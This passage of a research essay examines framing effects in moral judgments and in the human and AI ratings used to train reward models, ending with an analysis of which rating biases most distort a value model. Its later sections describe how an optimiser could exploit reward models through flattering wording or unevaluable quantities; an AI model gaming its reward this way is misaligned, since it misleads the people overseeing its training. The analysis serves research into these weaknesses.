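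Demaree-Cotton uses the difference between two groups to estimate how likely a participant is to answer differently when the order changes. In an experiment by Haidt and Baron, Nick sells a car by lying about a defect. Participants read versions in which the buyer was a stranger, an acquaintance or a friend. When the stranger came first, 88% judged it worse to deceive the friend than the stranger, compared with 66% when the friend came first. From this difference of 22 percentage points, Demaree-Cotton infers that a randomly chosen participant had a 22% chance of answering differently in the other order and a 78% chance of answering the same.

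Demaree-Cotton repeats this calculation for the other published studies that reported suitable figures. Across 30 statistically significant effects, nearly all of them order effects, people had on average an 80% chance of giving the same answer whichever version they saw. The figures ranged from 60% to 96%, and three of the four lowest came from one study with only 25 people in each order. Sinnott-Armstrong suggested that a 45% chance of error would be too high to justify a belief. Demaree-Cotton thinks 80% reliability is probably enough to justify a belief that people are prepared to revise, and she expects everyday moral views to be more stable than opinions about unusual dilemmas. The original disease problem would score only 50% on the same measure, but she leaves it out because participants chose a programme and gave no moral verdict.

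The 80% may be too high, because a difference between groups shows only the net change. Suppose 70% of people approve of an action under one wording and 50% under another. These totals would result if 20% of people switched from approval to disapproval and nobody switched the other way, but also if 50% switched to disapproval and 30% switched to approval. The share of people whose answer would change with the wording could therefore be anywhere from 20% to 80%. In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue that experiments that compare groups can't measure the extent of the problem. They therefore tested the same people under both versions for four types of framing, and they believe the results strengthen the evidence against the reliability of some moral judgments.

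Several influences may also affect a person's answer at once. If three independent influences each had a 20% chance of changing it, the chance that none would change it would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. Demaree-Cotton discusses this problem but says nobody has studied how such influences combine.

Andow (2016), in *Reliable but not home free?*, notes that consistent answers aren't necessarily reliable, since a person can give the same wrong answer every time. His main objection is that irrelevant features can change how strongly people hold a view without changing the view itself. In one trolley case, participants rated whether a man should open a trapdoor, on a scale from 1 to 6. The average was 3.24 in one order and 2.12 in the other. Both are below the midpoint of 3.5, but the first is close to neutral and the second is fairly firm. These averages are imprecise because the study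 had 25 people in each order.

Andow gives the example of John and Jane, who both think that people shouldn't claim benefits they aren't entitled to and that the state should help people with certain disabilities. John feels strongly about the first and Jane about the second, so they will probably favour different benefits systems. A researcher studying how people would trade one good against another therefore needs both their verdicts and the strength of those verdicts to be stable.

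The size of the effect on moral judgments is uncertain too. McDonald and colleagues found an average d of 0.50 across 146 experiments on positive and negative wordings, but only 0.22 after correcting for publication bias.

### Can conflicting preferences both be reasonable?

All these calculations treat a change of answer as a sign of error. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues in *Frame It Again* (2020) that a person can rationally hold different attitudes to one thing under different frames, even while knowing it is the same thing.

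One of Bermúdez's examples is Agamemnon, the Greek commander whose fleet can't sail to Troy until he sacrifices his daughter to the goddess Artemis. Agamemnon would rather follow Artemis's will than fail his ships and people, but he would rather fail them than murder his daughter. He knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act. Bermúdez thinks each description draws attention to real reasons that the other leaves in the background, so someone who considered only one would understand the act less well.

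Bermúdez defends only some framing effects in this way. His argument does little to justify the effect in the disease problem, because "200 people will be saved" and "400 people will die" give no new reason for preferring a sure programme to a gamble. It is more relevant to questions such as whether a tax is a burden on those who pay it or a contribution to those who need help.

We can describe Agamemnon's situation without any inconsistency. The act would obey the goddess and save the expedition, but it would also kill his daughter, so he has strong reasons on each side and hasn't decided between them. On this reading, he faces an ordinary dilemma, with conflicting reasons but no conflicting preferences. Bermúdez would have to show that each ranking is a complete preference, one that takes account of everything Agamemnon knows about the act.

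Even if Bermúdez is right, Agamemnon must either kill his daughter or spare her, and his two rankings lead to different choices. A researcher who accepted the defence would have good reason to ask about an outcome in several frames and report all the answers, but would still need a way to reach a verdict.

### Counting only the choices that no frame reverses

Economists who advise governments have the same difficulty. *Behavioral welfare economics* describes a growing body of work on whether they can keep deferring to people's preferences while accepting what psychologists have found. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a formal rule in *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009). They distinguish the available options from the frame, which includes any feature of the situation that may affect the choice but not the merits of the options. Under their rule, option A counts as better than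 option B only if the person never chooses B when A is available, in any admissible frame.

Suppose a patient with lung cancer prefers surgery to radiation when the outcomes are described in terms of survival, but radiation to surgery when the same outcomes are described in terms of deaths. Suppose she can also have the same radiation treatment at a hospital two hours further away.

| Treatments on offer | Her choice when she reads about survival | Her choice when she reads about deaths |
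|---|---|---|
| Surgery, nearby radiation | Surgery | Nearby radiation |
| Surgery, distant radiation | Surgery | Distant radiation |
| Nearby radiation, distant radiation | Nearby radiation | Nearby radiation |
| All three | Surgery | Nearby radiation |

She never goes to the distant hospital when she could go to the nearby one, so nearby radiation counts as better than distant radiation. But surgery counts as neither better nor worse than either form of radiation, because her choice between them depends on the wording. A doctor following the rule could advise her against the distant hospital but couldn't tell her whether to have surgery.

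The unsettled comparisons are not ties. If surgery were exactly as good as nearby radiation, it would have to be better than distant radiation, but the rule doesn't imply that it is.

An incomplete ranking has the advantage that it is never circular. The rule ranks one option above another only if people never choose the lower option when the higher one is available. Suppose it ranked A above B, B above C, and C above A. Someone offered all three would have to choose one of them, but any choice would break the rule's condition because a higher-ranked option would be available.

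The patient's ranking depends on which frames the analyst accepts. It is complete, with surgery first, if the analyst accepts only the wording about survival, but surgery comes last if only the wording about deaths is accepted. Bernheim and Rangel allow analysts to exclude a frame when there is evidence that the person misunderstood the options, but both sets of figures here are accurate. An analyst might prefer a description that gives both sets, although DeKay's experiment still found a framing effect, though a smaller one, when the options were fully described.

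Taken literally, the rule is also too strict for real data, because people make slips. Someone with a 5% chance of a slip on each question has a 64% chance of at least one slip in 20 questions about the same pair of options, and a single slip removes the pair from the ranking. Researchers would have to replace "never" with "rarely" and decide what rate counts as rare.

The rule also favours joint evaluation without a stated reason. It is based only on choices in which both options were on offer, so what people would pay for each set of dinnerware alone can't count against their choice between the two.

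### Is there a preference to recover?

Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticize the wider project of recovering people's underlying preferences in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016). They think many behavioural economists imagine a person as a rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell, and try to recover the agent's preferences by working out what the person would choose without the faults. Infante and his co-authors object that nobody has shown that such preferences exist.

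They discuss the cafeteria made famous by Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, in which diners tend to take whatever food is displayed most prominently. Suppose a diner takes cake when the cake is at the front and fruit when the fruit is. Even with full information, unlimited attention and perfect logic, he could still want whichever he noticed first. He hasn't made a mistake in reasoning in either case, so correcting his mistakes wouldn't reveal what he really prefers.

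This criticism mostly doesn't apply to Bernheim and Rangel's basic rule, because the rule relies on choices and doesn't need to assume a hidden preference behind them. It leaves cake and fruit unranked. An analyst who excludes some frames in order to rank such options is more open to the criticism, and has to explain why choices in the remaining frames should count for more.

People do sometimes recognize a mistake. Many of Frisch's participants, for example, agreed that they should have treated the two versions of the disease problem alike. But someone can accept that two answers should match without knowing which one to change.

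## Do the same effects appear in the ratings used to train AI systems?

Developers pay people to score chatbot replies or choose between them, and use the answers to train models. These raters do much the same work as the participants who judged programmers and coral reefs, so their answers may depend in the same ways on how the question is asked. This is hard to check because most training datasets contain each item only once, in one wording and with one form of answer. Researchers have therefore searched existing datasets for nearly identical items or collected their own ratings.

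### Similar requests in different words

Ghafouri and colleagues searched PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100. A language model converted each request into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Only seven pairs of requests had lists with a cosine similarity of at least 0.70, where 1 means the lists point in the same direction. One member of the team judged that three pairs made the same request in different words, and that the other four differed in ways that ought to matter, such as how graphically a story should describe cruelty to a cat.

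The table gives the results for the three pairs with the same request. The last column is the share of people whose two ratings differed by more than 30 points.

| Request | Average rating, one wording | Average rating, other wording | Differed by over 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
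| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |

The same person rated both wordings in 281 cases across the three pairs. The ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of these cases and by 15 points or less in 70.8%. One person rated one of the reactor requests 100 and the other 0. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret the large differences as a sign of constructed preferences.

For training, the averages matter as much as the 16.7%. More than a fifth of people gave the two app requests very different ratings, but the differences went in both directions and nearly cancelled out. A model trained to predict the average rating would learn almost the same score from either wording. The reactor requests are more worrying, because one wording was rated 15 points lower on average, and collecting more ratings wouldn't remove that gap.

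The wordings are also only nearly equivalent. In the disease problem, anyone can work out that if 200 of 600 people survive, 400 die. Neither app request can be worked out from the other in this way. One asks how a security researcher would look for weaknesses "without exploiting them", while the other asks for detailed steps and leaves out that reassurance. The Goldman Sachs requests ask different questions, one about the degrees senior executives commonly hold and the other about where the chief executive studied. A person who rates such requests differently may have noticed a real difference. The similarity threshold was also fairly loose. The researchers required 0.90 for another dataset, but no pair in PluriHarms reached 0.80.

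Some people would have changed their ratings even if the wording had stayed the same. In PRISM, the other dataset, people scored chatbot replies, and some scored the same reply to the same prompt more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points, with an average difference of 35. One person scored a chatbot's ordinary reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers picked these cases because the scores differed, so we can't use them to work out how often people repeat their scores. Without that figure, we can't say how much of the 16.7% comes from the wording. The Goldman Sachs pair is a poor substitute for it, because most people rated both requests close to zero, which left little room for their two ratings to differ.

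Ghafouri and colleagues also surveyed 15 people, who rated two pairs of requests. The wording had a statistically significant effect on the average rating for one pair. Two of the participants (about 13%) gave ratings at least 15 points apart for one or both pairs, which is hard to reconcile with the reported average shift of 17.7 points. The survey is too small to add much evidence in any case.

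Another of their results suggests that inconsistent raters might bias a dataset toward lower harm ratings. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the less consistent half, and removing the less consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. But the researchers measured consistency by comparing how much a person's ratings varied among requests on one theme, such as self-harm, with how much they varied among a random selection of all the requests that person rated. Requests on one theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are, so someone who carefully told them apart could count as inconsistent. The result may therefore be weak evidence that unreliable raters are more lenient.

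### Ratings and choices

The 2023 study by Bansal and colleagues is the closest counterpart to the experiments on pricing and choosing gambles. Its chatbot, Alpaca-7B, and its AI rater, GPT-3.5-Turbo, are long out of date, so the results for human raters are of more lasting interest.

Thirteen workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk rated 1,000 of the chatbot's replies one at a time, from 1 to 7. Another thirteen saw the same replies in 500 pairs and, for each pair, chose the better reply or called them equal. Four workers judged each item, and the researchers combined the judgments of three. They then treated the higher-rated reply in each pair as preferred and compared that with the workers' choice. They did the same for GPT-3.5-Turbo, with 42,000 pairs.

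| Result of comparing ratings with choices | Human raters | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Same winner, or a tie both times | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| A winner one time and a tie the other | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Human ratings and choices disagreed in about 59% of comparisons. In three-quarters of those disagreements, one method produced a tie. Ties are easy to produce on a seven-point scale, since a person may give two good replies a 6 and still slightly prefer one. A strict reversal, in which the ratings favoured one reply and the choices favoured the other, occurred in 14.2% of all comparisons, or 34% of those in which both methods produced a winner. The latter figure would be about 50% if the ratings were unrelated to the choices.

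A third is still a lot, but people who answer the same question disagree about as often. Bansal and colleagues compared one worker's choices with the majority choice of three others and found 62.7% agreement, counting half an agreement when only one side called the replies equal. Ratings and choices agreed fully in 40.6% of cases and by half in 45.0%, which gives about 63% on the same measure.

This comparison isn't quite fair, because one worker's choice is noisier than the combined judgment of three. Two panels of three that both made choices would probably agree more than 62.7% of the time, so choosing instead of rating may have a real effect. But different people did the two tasks, so differences between the groups could also explain part of the gap. Bansal and colleagues found that ratings and choices disagreed mostly about replies of similar quality, as we would expect from noise.

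### The same scale, alone or in pairs

The main comparison changed both the response scale and whether raters saw replies alone or in pairs. Bansal and colleagues also ran a test in which raters scored each reply from 1 to 7 in both conditions, so only the replies' presentation, alone or in pairs, changed. The preferences implied by the two sets of ratings differed in 58% of 500 comparisons. Bansal and colleagues don't specify whether people or GPT-3.5-Turbo gave these ratings.

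At first sight, this is good evidence that evaluation mode matters even when the response scale doesn't change. But a high rate of disagreement is easy to get without any effect of mode. Suppose that two replies are equally good and that a rater gives each of them a 5 or a 6 at random. The ratings will tie half the time, and each reply will win a quarter of the time. If the rater scores both replies again in exactly the same way, the chance of getting the same result is:

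(½ × ½) + (¼ × ¼) + (¼ × ¼) = 37.5%

The two rounds will therefore disagree 62.5% of the time, more than the 58% in the real test, even though the question hasn't changed. Real replies aren't all equally good, so noise probably causes less disagreement than this. To estimate the effect of evaluation mode, the researchers would need to have raters score each reply on its own twice, then compare the 58% with how often those two rounds disagree.

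Developers could collect this information cheaply. Ghafouri and colleagues calculate that for a job with 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each, repeating 5% of the items would add 500 ratings and $250 to the $5,000 budget. They recommend putting at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat, so that people don't just remember their first answer.

There is also little evidence about which qualities matter more to raters when they compare replies. Bansal and colleagues asked some workers to explain their answers, and suggest in their abstract that people rate denser replies higher but care more about accuracy when choosing between two. But in an example they discuss in detail, workers who chose between two replies preferred the denser one, while those who rated the replies separately marked it down for being dense and for not following the instructions.

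### Do the differences reach the trained model?

Bansal and colleagues also trained reward models, which predict how highly a rater would score a reply, much as a value model would score a future. They trained one kind on ratings and another on choices, using the two methods described in the first section. They had too few human answers to train on, so they took all the training data from GPT-3.5-Turbo.

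They then used the reward models to improve Alpaca-7B. The chatbot wrote 64 replies to each of 553 instructions, and a reward model picked the one it scored highest. Human judges compared these picks with replies from an older OpenAI model, and a tie counted as half a win.

When the judges chose between replies, Alpaca-7B won 33.9% of the time without a reward model, 39.2% with the reward model trained on ratings and 45.1% with the one trained on choices. Training on choices therefore seemed to help about twice as much as training on ratings. But when the judges rated the replies one at a time, the win rate rose by 5.0 points with the reward model trained on ratings and by 4.3 points with the one trained on choices.

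Bansal and colleagues conclude that each way of judging, by rating or by choosing, favours the model trained in the same way. The evidence for rating is weak, because a difference of 0.7 points across 553 instructions is too small to be meaningful. A safer conclusion is that the advantage of training on choices appeared only when people judged by choosing. A developer who both trains and tests a model on choices could therefore overestimate the improvement. The result also can't show that reward models learn human inconsistencies, because the training data came from an AI rater.

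### Changing the question on purpose

A developer who knows that answers depend on the question could look for a question that suits the training method. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this with a simple driving game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. Each move subtracted one point, each coin added one, and reaching the destination added 50. After learning these rules, people saw pairs of short drives and answered questions such as "Which path do you prefer?"

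That question is ambiguous, because a person can judge a drive by the points it has earned so far or by how well it has been driven. Take two invented drives of three moves, both of which start six moves from the destination:

- **Coins:** The driver collects two coins but ends up seven moves from the destination. The drive has earned −3 + 2 = −1 point, and can earn at most 50 − 7 = 43 more, for a total of 42.
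- **Direct:** The driver heads straight for the destination and ends up three moves away. The drive has earned −3 points, and can earn 50 − 3 = 47 more, for a total of 44.

Someone who judges the drives by points earned so far will prefer the first by two points, while someone who judges by points the driver has thrown away will prefer the second by two points, because 44 is the best possible total. The Bradley-Terry formula predicts that 88% of people would choose the first drive if everyone judged by points earned, and 12% if everyone judged by points thrown away. If the training method assumes people judge one way when they actually judge the other way, it will learn the wrong values from honest, consistent answers.

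Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways of moving people toward one interpretation: displaying the relevant number beside each drive, teaching people to calculate it, and changing only the wording of the question. Displaying the number worked for both interpretations, even though nobody told participants to use it. Teaching people to calculate it also worked for both, with only ten people in each group. But when people learned the method in one game and then judged drives in another, only the training on points earned still had a reliable effect. The researchers suspect that the other calculation was too tiring.

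Changing the question also moved answers in the intended direction, but the effect was statistically significant only for some interpretations in some versions of the game. The new questions had different meanings, so changing them was closer to clearing up an ambiguity and doesn't count as a framing effect. Participants knew the value of every move and coin, which let the researchers check whether the training method had recovered the right values.

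Raters may also answer differently if they know what their answers are for. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research by Treiman and others in which people changed their judgments when they believed they were training an AI system. Some set aside their own opinions to teach the system a norm they thought it should follow.

### Is "worst" the reverse of "best"?

Once a reward model exists, researchers can test how its scores depend on the question without asking people anything. Christian, Kirk and colleagues did this with ten leading open reward models in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025). They gave each model a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever in one word, and had it score every possible one-token reply. A token is a word, part of a word or some other short piece of text, and the models' vocabularies ranged from about 128,000 to 256,000 tokens.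 One small model's highest-scoring replies included "love", "wonder" and "hope".

The models distinguished more finely between positive words than between negative ones. This pattern reversed when the researchers switched to a negative prompt.

The reward models don't treat "worst" as the exact reverse of "best", so we can't work out their scores for "worst" by reversing the signs of their scores for "best". Suppose a model is asked for the best thing and gives "joy" 4 points, "fun" 2, "pain" −3 and "grief" −3.5. Reversing the signs would move "grief" and "pain" to the top, but they would still be only half a point apart, while "joy" and "fun" would still be two points apart. The real models instead made larger distinctions among the words that fitted the prompt than among the others, whether the prompt asked for the best thing or the worst.

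Christian and colleagues compare this to framing effects in people. The comparison is loose, because a framing effect involves two descriptions of the same facts, while asking for the best thing and asking for the worst thing are different questions. The result is closer to a failure of procedure invariance, since one might expect the same ranking from best to worst whichever end the question started from.

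The cause is also unclear. The reward models could have learned the pattern from human choices or inherited it from the language models they were built from. Some of their other scoring tendencies have no obvious connection with what people value. For example, they gave higher scores to common tokens, and models with similar training, including some from the same developer, ranked words very differently. The scores were also for one-word answers, while reward models normally score full replies.

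### AI judges

Developers often use AI models in place of human raters to produce training data and to compare finished chatbots. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested whether irrelevant features of style influence AI judges more when they compare two replies or when they score each reply alone. They used four open models as judges, two small and two large, from the Llama and Qwen families.

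In the main test, each judge first gave its preference between replies to questions from MT-Bench, a standard set of 80. Another AI model then rewrote the losing reply to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, with instructions not to change the facts or correct any mistakes. When the judges compared the replies again, they switched to the rewritten one in about 35% of cases. When they scored each reply alone, from 1 to 7, their preference switched in only about 9% of cases. The results were similar for all three styles and all four judges.

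Some of the switches in both conditions may have been justified. The rewriting model was much newer than the chatbots that wrote the original replies, and it could have improved them in unintended ways. Such improvements wouldn't easily explain why the judges switched so much more often when they compared replies.

Another possible explanation is that a scale from 1 to 7 is too coarse to register most differences between replies. Tripathi and colleagues also showed the judges pairs of replies that followed the same three formatting instructions equally well. Separate scores were tied in 85% to 93% of these pairs, while judges who could see both replies called them equal in only 2% to 7%. The ties were correct here, but judges who give most replies the same score will seldom change their verdict, even when changing it would be an improvement.

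In another experiment, separate scores were sensitive enough to detect real faults, which is evidence against this explanation. One reply followed all three formatting instructions, and the other broke one, two or all of them. With plain replies, the two large judges could usually tell which was better, whether they compared the replies or scored them separately. The researchers then made the worse reply more assertive. Comparisons became much less accurate, especially when the worse reply broke only one or two instructions, but separate scores were about as accurate as before.

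Comparison increased the influence of style, even though the judges were explicitly told to consider only whether the replies followed the formatting instructions. Bohnet and her co-authors found nearly the opposite with employers, who used performance scores more when they compared candidates. The result also conflicts with Li and Hsee's account, in which comparison reduces the influence of features that people think shouldn't count.

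Evaluability may explain part of the difference. A judge can count paragraphs without seeing another reply, so a comparison adds little information about formatting. A reply's assertiveness may be harder to notice until a milder reply appears beside it. If so, separate scores should lose their advantage when the quality that matters is hard to judge without a comparison, as with the number of programs a job candidate has written. Tripathi and colleagues didn't test such cases or any human judges.

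Tripathi and colleagues rewrote the replies of the three lowest-ranked chatbots to make them more assertive. These chatbots then rose considerably in a ranking based on comparing replies, but much less in one based on scoring each reply separately.

### Position and the other options

AI judges are also sensitive to the order in which they see two replies. Bansal and colleagues showed GPT-3.5-Turbo each pair in both orders and recorded a tie whenever its choice changed. They recorded ties for 47% of pairs, and because the model was instructed to choose one reply or the other, the order seems to have decided its answer in those cases. Tripathi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT models out of their tests partly because those models strongly favoured one position, and combined the judgments from both orders for the judges they did use.

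How two replies are ranked can also depend on the other replies in the set. Tripathi and colleagues had two Llama 3 models rank three replies at a time, then replaced one of the three with a different reply. This reversed the ranking of the other two in 7% to 17% of cases, depending on the model and the replaced reply's position. Reversals were more common when the replaced reply came first than when it came last, even though the other two were shown in the same order.

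The same two models also gave circular answers. The larger model did so in 7.6% of cases and the smaller one in 10.8%, preferring reply A to B and B to C, but not A to C. Bradley-Terry training gives each reply a single score, so it can't represent circular preferences or a ranking that depends on a third reply.

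## Which effects would most distort a value model trained on rated futures?

An effect that changes one person's answer doesn't always damage a model trained on thousands of answers. The harm depends on whether the error averages out as developers collect more data, whether it can reverse the ranking of two futures, whether it grows when the model scores futures more extreme than any in its training data, and whether an optimiser can exploit it. An optimiser is any process that searches for whatever the model scores highest, such as a planning system that compares thousands of policies.

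No published experiment seems to have trained a model on described futures while varying the wording, the order or the evaluation mode, though one may exist. The closest is a driving-game study in which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues varied the question they asked participants and trained a model on the answers. Their participants judged short drives and knew what every move was worth, which nobody knows about a possible future. The calculations below therefore use invented figures, which can illustrate how each error would behave but not how large it would be in practice.

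### Large numbers judged alone

Take the futures J, with many cures and a lost city, and S, with far fewer cures and no loss. Give J 0.8 for cures and −1 for loss, and give S 0.2 for cures and 0 for loss. Suppose that people who see both futures weight cures at 1 and loss at 0.4, and that these weights reflect what they value:

- **J:** 1 × 0.8 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.4
- **S:** 1 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.2

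J is better. People who see only one future find the number of cures harder to evaluate. Suppose this reduces the weight on cures to 0.25:

- **J:** 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.4 × (−1) = −0.2
- **S:** 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.05

Now S is better. If the weight on cures is w, J leads by 0.6w − 0.4, so S ranks above J when w falls below two thirds. Real weights may fall much further. When Hsee's students didn't know the range of exam scores, 300 extra points raised Jane's rating by less than a seventh as much as when they did.

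More ratings wouldn't correct the mistake. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's answers but isn't an input to the model, such as the rater's income or mood. They prove that regression on ratings converges to the average value over all the hidden contexts in the data. If every rating comes from separate evaluation, raters give cures too little weight in every context, and a million ratings will only make the model's estimate of −0.2 for J more precise.

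The error also grows with the size of the future. The model undervalues J's cures by 0.6, and it would undervalue ten times as many cures by 6. It still ranks some futures correctly, because enough cures will outweigh the city even at the lower weight, but it rejects every trade in which the extra cures are worth between one and four times as much as the loss. If cures and losses are both ten times larger, choosing S gives up 2 points instead of 0.2.

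A constant weight of 0.25 may even be too high. In the survey about oil ponds, people offered 10% more to save 100 times as many birds. A model that learned and extrapolated this pattern would value 2,000 birds at $80 and 20 million at about $97.

An optimiser could exploit this without deceiving raters. It would give up things that raters can't evaluate to get outcomes that they easily recognise as good. In the example, it would save the city by giving up cures worth almost four times as much, and the model would score this as an improvement.

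### A preference for one side of the screen

Position bias is much less dangerous. Suppose a rater prefers future A to future B by 1 on the Bradley-Terry scale, and so would choose A 73% of the time without position bias. If whichever future appears on the left gets a bonus of 0.8, the rater chooses A 86% of the time when it is on the left and 55% when it is on the right. When A appears equally often on each side, the rater chooses it 70% of the time overall, which is close to the unbiased 73%.

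Balanced positions preserve the winner whatever the size of the bonus. Let d be A's true lead over B and b the bonus for being on the left. With σ as the logistic function, A's overall chance of winning is

½[σ(d + b) + σ(d − b)]

A wins more than half the time if σ(d + b) > 1 − σ(d − b). The logistic curve is symmetric, so 1 − σ(d − b) equals σ(b − d), and the condition becomes σ(d + b) > σ(b − d). Since the curve always rises, this is true exactly when d + b > b − d, which simplifies to d > 0. So the better future wins the majority of comparisons, whatever the value of b.

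The proof assumes a very large number of answers. With a bonus of 10, A would win only 50.005% of the time, and developers would struggle to tell this from a tie. The proof also assumes that developers show A equally often on each side. If A were always on the right and the bonus were 1.2, A would win 45% of the time and lose the comparison.

The result extends to rankings of many futures. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, given unlimited comparisons of randomly selected pairs, Bradley-Terry training ranks options by their average chance of beating the others, which voting theorists call the Borda count. Both terms in the formula above rise with d, so a better future is more likely to beat any given rival and gets a higher Borda count.

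The error from position bias is also bounded. A model trained on comparisons that A wins 70% of the time infers a value gap of 0.87 when the true gap is 1. As the true gap increases, the shortfall approaches 0.29. An optimiser can't exploit this bias, because the trained value model scores one future at a time, with no left or right position.

### Wording that goes with content

The wording of a description often depends on what it describes, unlike the order in which two futures are shown. People who like an idea describe it favourably, and they may also write most of the descriptions of it.

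Suppose favourable wording raises a rating by b points compared with unfavourable wording. Let v(A) be the rating that futures of kind A deserve under unfavourable wording, and p(A) the share of their descriptions that are favourable. Their average rating is v(A) + b × p(A). The difference between the average ratings of two kinds of future, A and B, is then

[v(A) − v(B)] + b[p(A) − p(B)]

The second part is the bias. Suppose that, on a seven-point scale, futures with space settlements deserve 5.0 and similar futures without them deserve 5.2, and that favourable wording adds half a point to a rating. If 80% of the descriptions with settlements are worded favourably, compared with 20% of those without, the average ratings would be 5.4 and 5.3. The worse kind of future gets the higher average, and collecting more ratings would not correct this.

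The same thing happens with a quantity such as population. If the rating is y = wx + bf plus random error, where x is the quantity and f is 1 for favourable wording and 0 otherwise, a regression of y on x alone gives a slope of Cov(x, y)/Var(x). Substituting for y turns this into

w + b × Cov(x, f)/Var(x)

If larger quantities tend to come with favourable wording, the covariance in the last term is positive and the model overestimates how much people care about the quantity.

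Choosing the wording at random removes both biases, because each kind of future then gets favourable wording equally often. This makes p(A) − p(B) and the covariance both zero, apart from chance differences that shrink as the data grow. The averages in the example become 5.25 and 5.45, so the better kind of future leads by its true margin of 0.2.

Randomizing works only if favourable wording raises the ratings of both kinds of future equally. Suppose it adds 0.9 points for settlements, which are easy to romanticize, and 0.1 for everything else. Randomizing then adds 0.45 to the average for settlements and 0.05 to the other average, and settlements lead by 0.2. DeKay's results make unequal effects likely, because mentioning different halves of the same facts could triple the usual framing effect or reverse it.

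Random wording also leaves the model vulnerable to an optimiser that writes the descriptions. A value model usually reads text, so it can learn to add half a point for favourable wording. Randomising makes this easier to learn because similar futures appear with both favourable and unfavourable wording. The model will then give 5.5 to a favourable description of a space settlement and 5.2 to an unfavourable description of the better alternative.

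An optimiser that searches through thousands of descriptions will tend to find the futures that gain most from flattering wording, along with phrases that no rater has ever judged. The gains from wording would cancel if it described every future equally favourably. Randomising the training data does nothing to prevent this selection.

There is evidence that reward models have this weakness. *reWordBench* (2025), a set of tests from Meta, alters reward models' inputs in ways that preserve their meaning or the correct ranking. Even minor changes substantially reduced the accuracy of the best models of the time, and some models did significantly worse than chance. Confusion alone should only have lowered accuracy towards chance, so the below-chance results suggest that some changes pushed the models towards the wrong answer, which an optimiser could exploit.

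### Earlier scenarios and the form of the answer

Seeing other scenarios first has an effect that is harder to remove than position bias, because it changes judgments of some scenarios much more than others. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that choices reveal how options rank by average value if hidden context disturbs each option independently and in the same way. This condition fails when an earlier scenario lowers ratings of one future but not another.

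Order effects probably do limited damage, however. In a long survey with a random order, people judge every future after a similar mixture of others. The model therefore learns how people judge a future after seeing others from the survey, which may be a reasonable thing to learn. An optimiser can't exploit the order later, because the model scores each future separately. It could exploit the order only by choosing which futures to show raters during training.

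Whether raters choose between futures or score each one matters more, because choices don't record how strongly a rater prefers one future. Suppose that 80% of raters think A is one point better than B, while 20% see a danger in A and think it is ten points worse. A wins 80% of the choices, but its average rating is 1.2 points lower than B's. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students about university. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about grants for poor students, so training on users' choices teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less, even though a few users badly need the information.

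Ratings can be the worse guide, since a small group with extreme views can determine the average. But anyone who wants a value model to reflect how bad disasters are should be wary of a method that gives mild and desperate preferences the same weight.

When there are more than two futures, training on choices can also change which future ranks first depending on which others are included. Suppose 51% of raters rank three futures A, B, C, and the other 49% rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to each of the others, so A wins 51% of the time on average. But B beats A 49% of the time and C every time, for an average of 74.5%. Bradley-Terry training therefore puts B first, though it would have put A first if developers had left out C.

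The method's ranking of A and B depends on whether C is included, which is harder to defend than preferring B as a compromise that nobody ranks last. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted ranking can be wrong even when the majority picks the option with the higher average value in every pair.

### Which effect is worst?

The table compares the five effects. The entries are judgments based on the arguments above.

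| Effect | Averages out? | Reverses rankings? | Grows outside the training range? | Can an optimiser exploit it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate evaluation of quantities | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wording | Only if random and equally strong for all futures | Yes | Probably, with unfamiliar wording | Yes, if it writes the descriptions |
| Form of the answer | No | Yes | Unknown | To some extent |
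| Earlier scenarios | Not fully | Yes | Unknown | Hardly |
| Position | Yes, if balanced | No | No | No |

Separate evaluation of quantities is probably the most damaging effect because it fails all four tests, even when the developers are careful and the descriptions are fair. Futures can also differ in size far more than the job candidates and dinner sets in most of the experiments, so an error that grows with size matters more for a model of futures than for a model of chatbot replies.

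Wording comes second because developers can partly control it, by randomizing it and by stopping an optimiser from writing its own descriptions. If they let the optimiser write freely, wording could become the worst problem, since flattering phrases are much easier to find than better futures.

The ranking of the next two effects is less certain. The form of the answer affects every item in a dataset, and the difference between mean ratings and Borda counts persists even with unlimited data. The order of scenarios has produced some large reversals in experiments with two cases, but nobody knows how much of the effect remains in a survey with hundreds of cases. Position ranks last as long as developers balance it.

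### Does comparison have faults of its own?

This ranking treats the weights from joint evaluation as the true ones, but they may not be, because comparison can exaggerate differences, as distinction bias shows. Suppose the true weight on cures is 1 but comparison raises it to 1.5. At the true weight, a future with 0.5 for cures that loses the city scores 0.1, which is worse than S at 0.2. At the inflated weight, it scores 0.35, which is better than S at 0.3.

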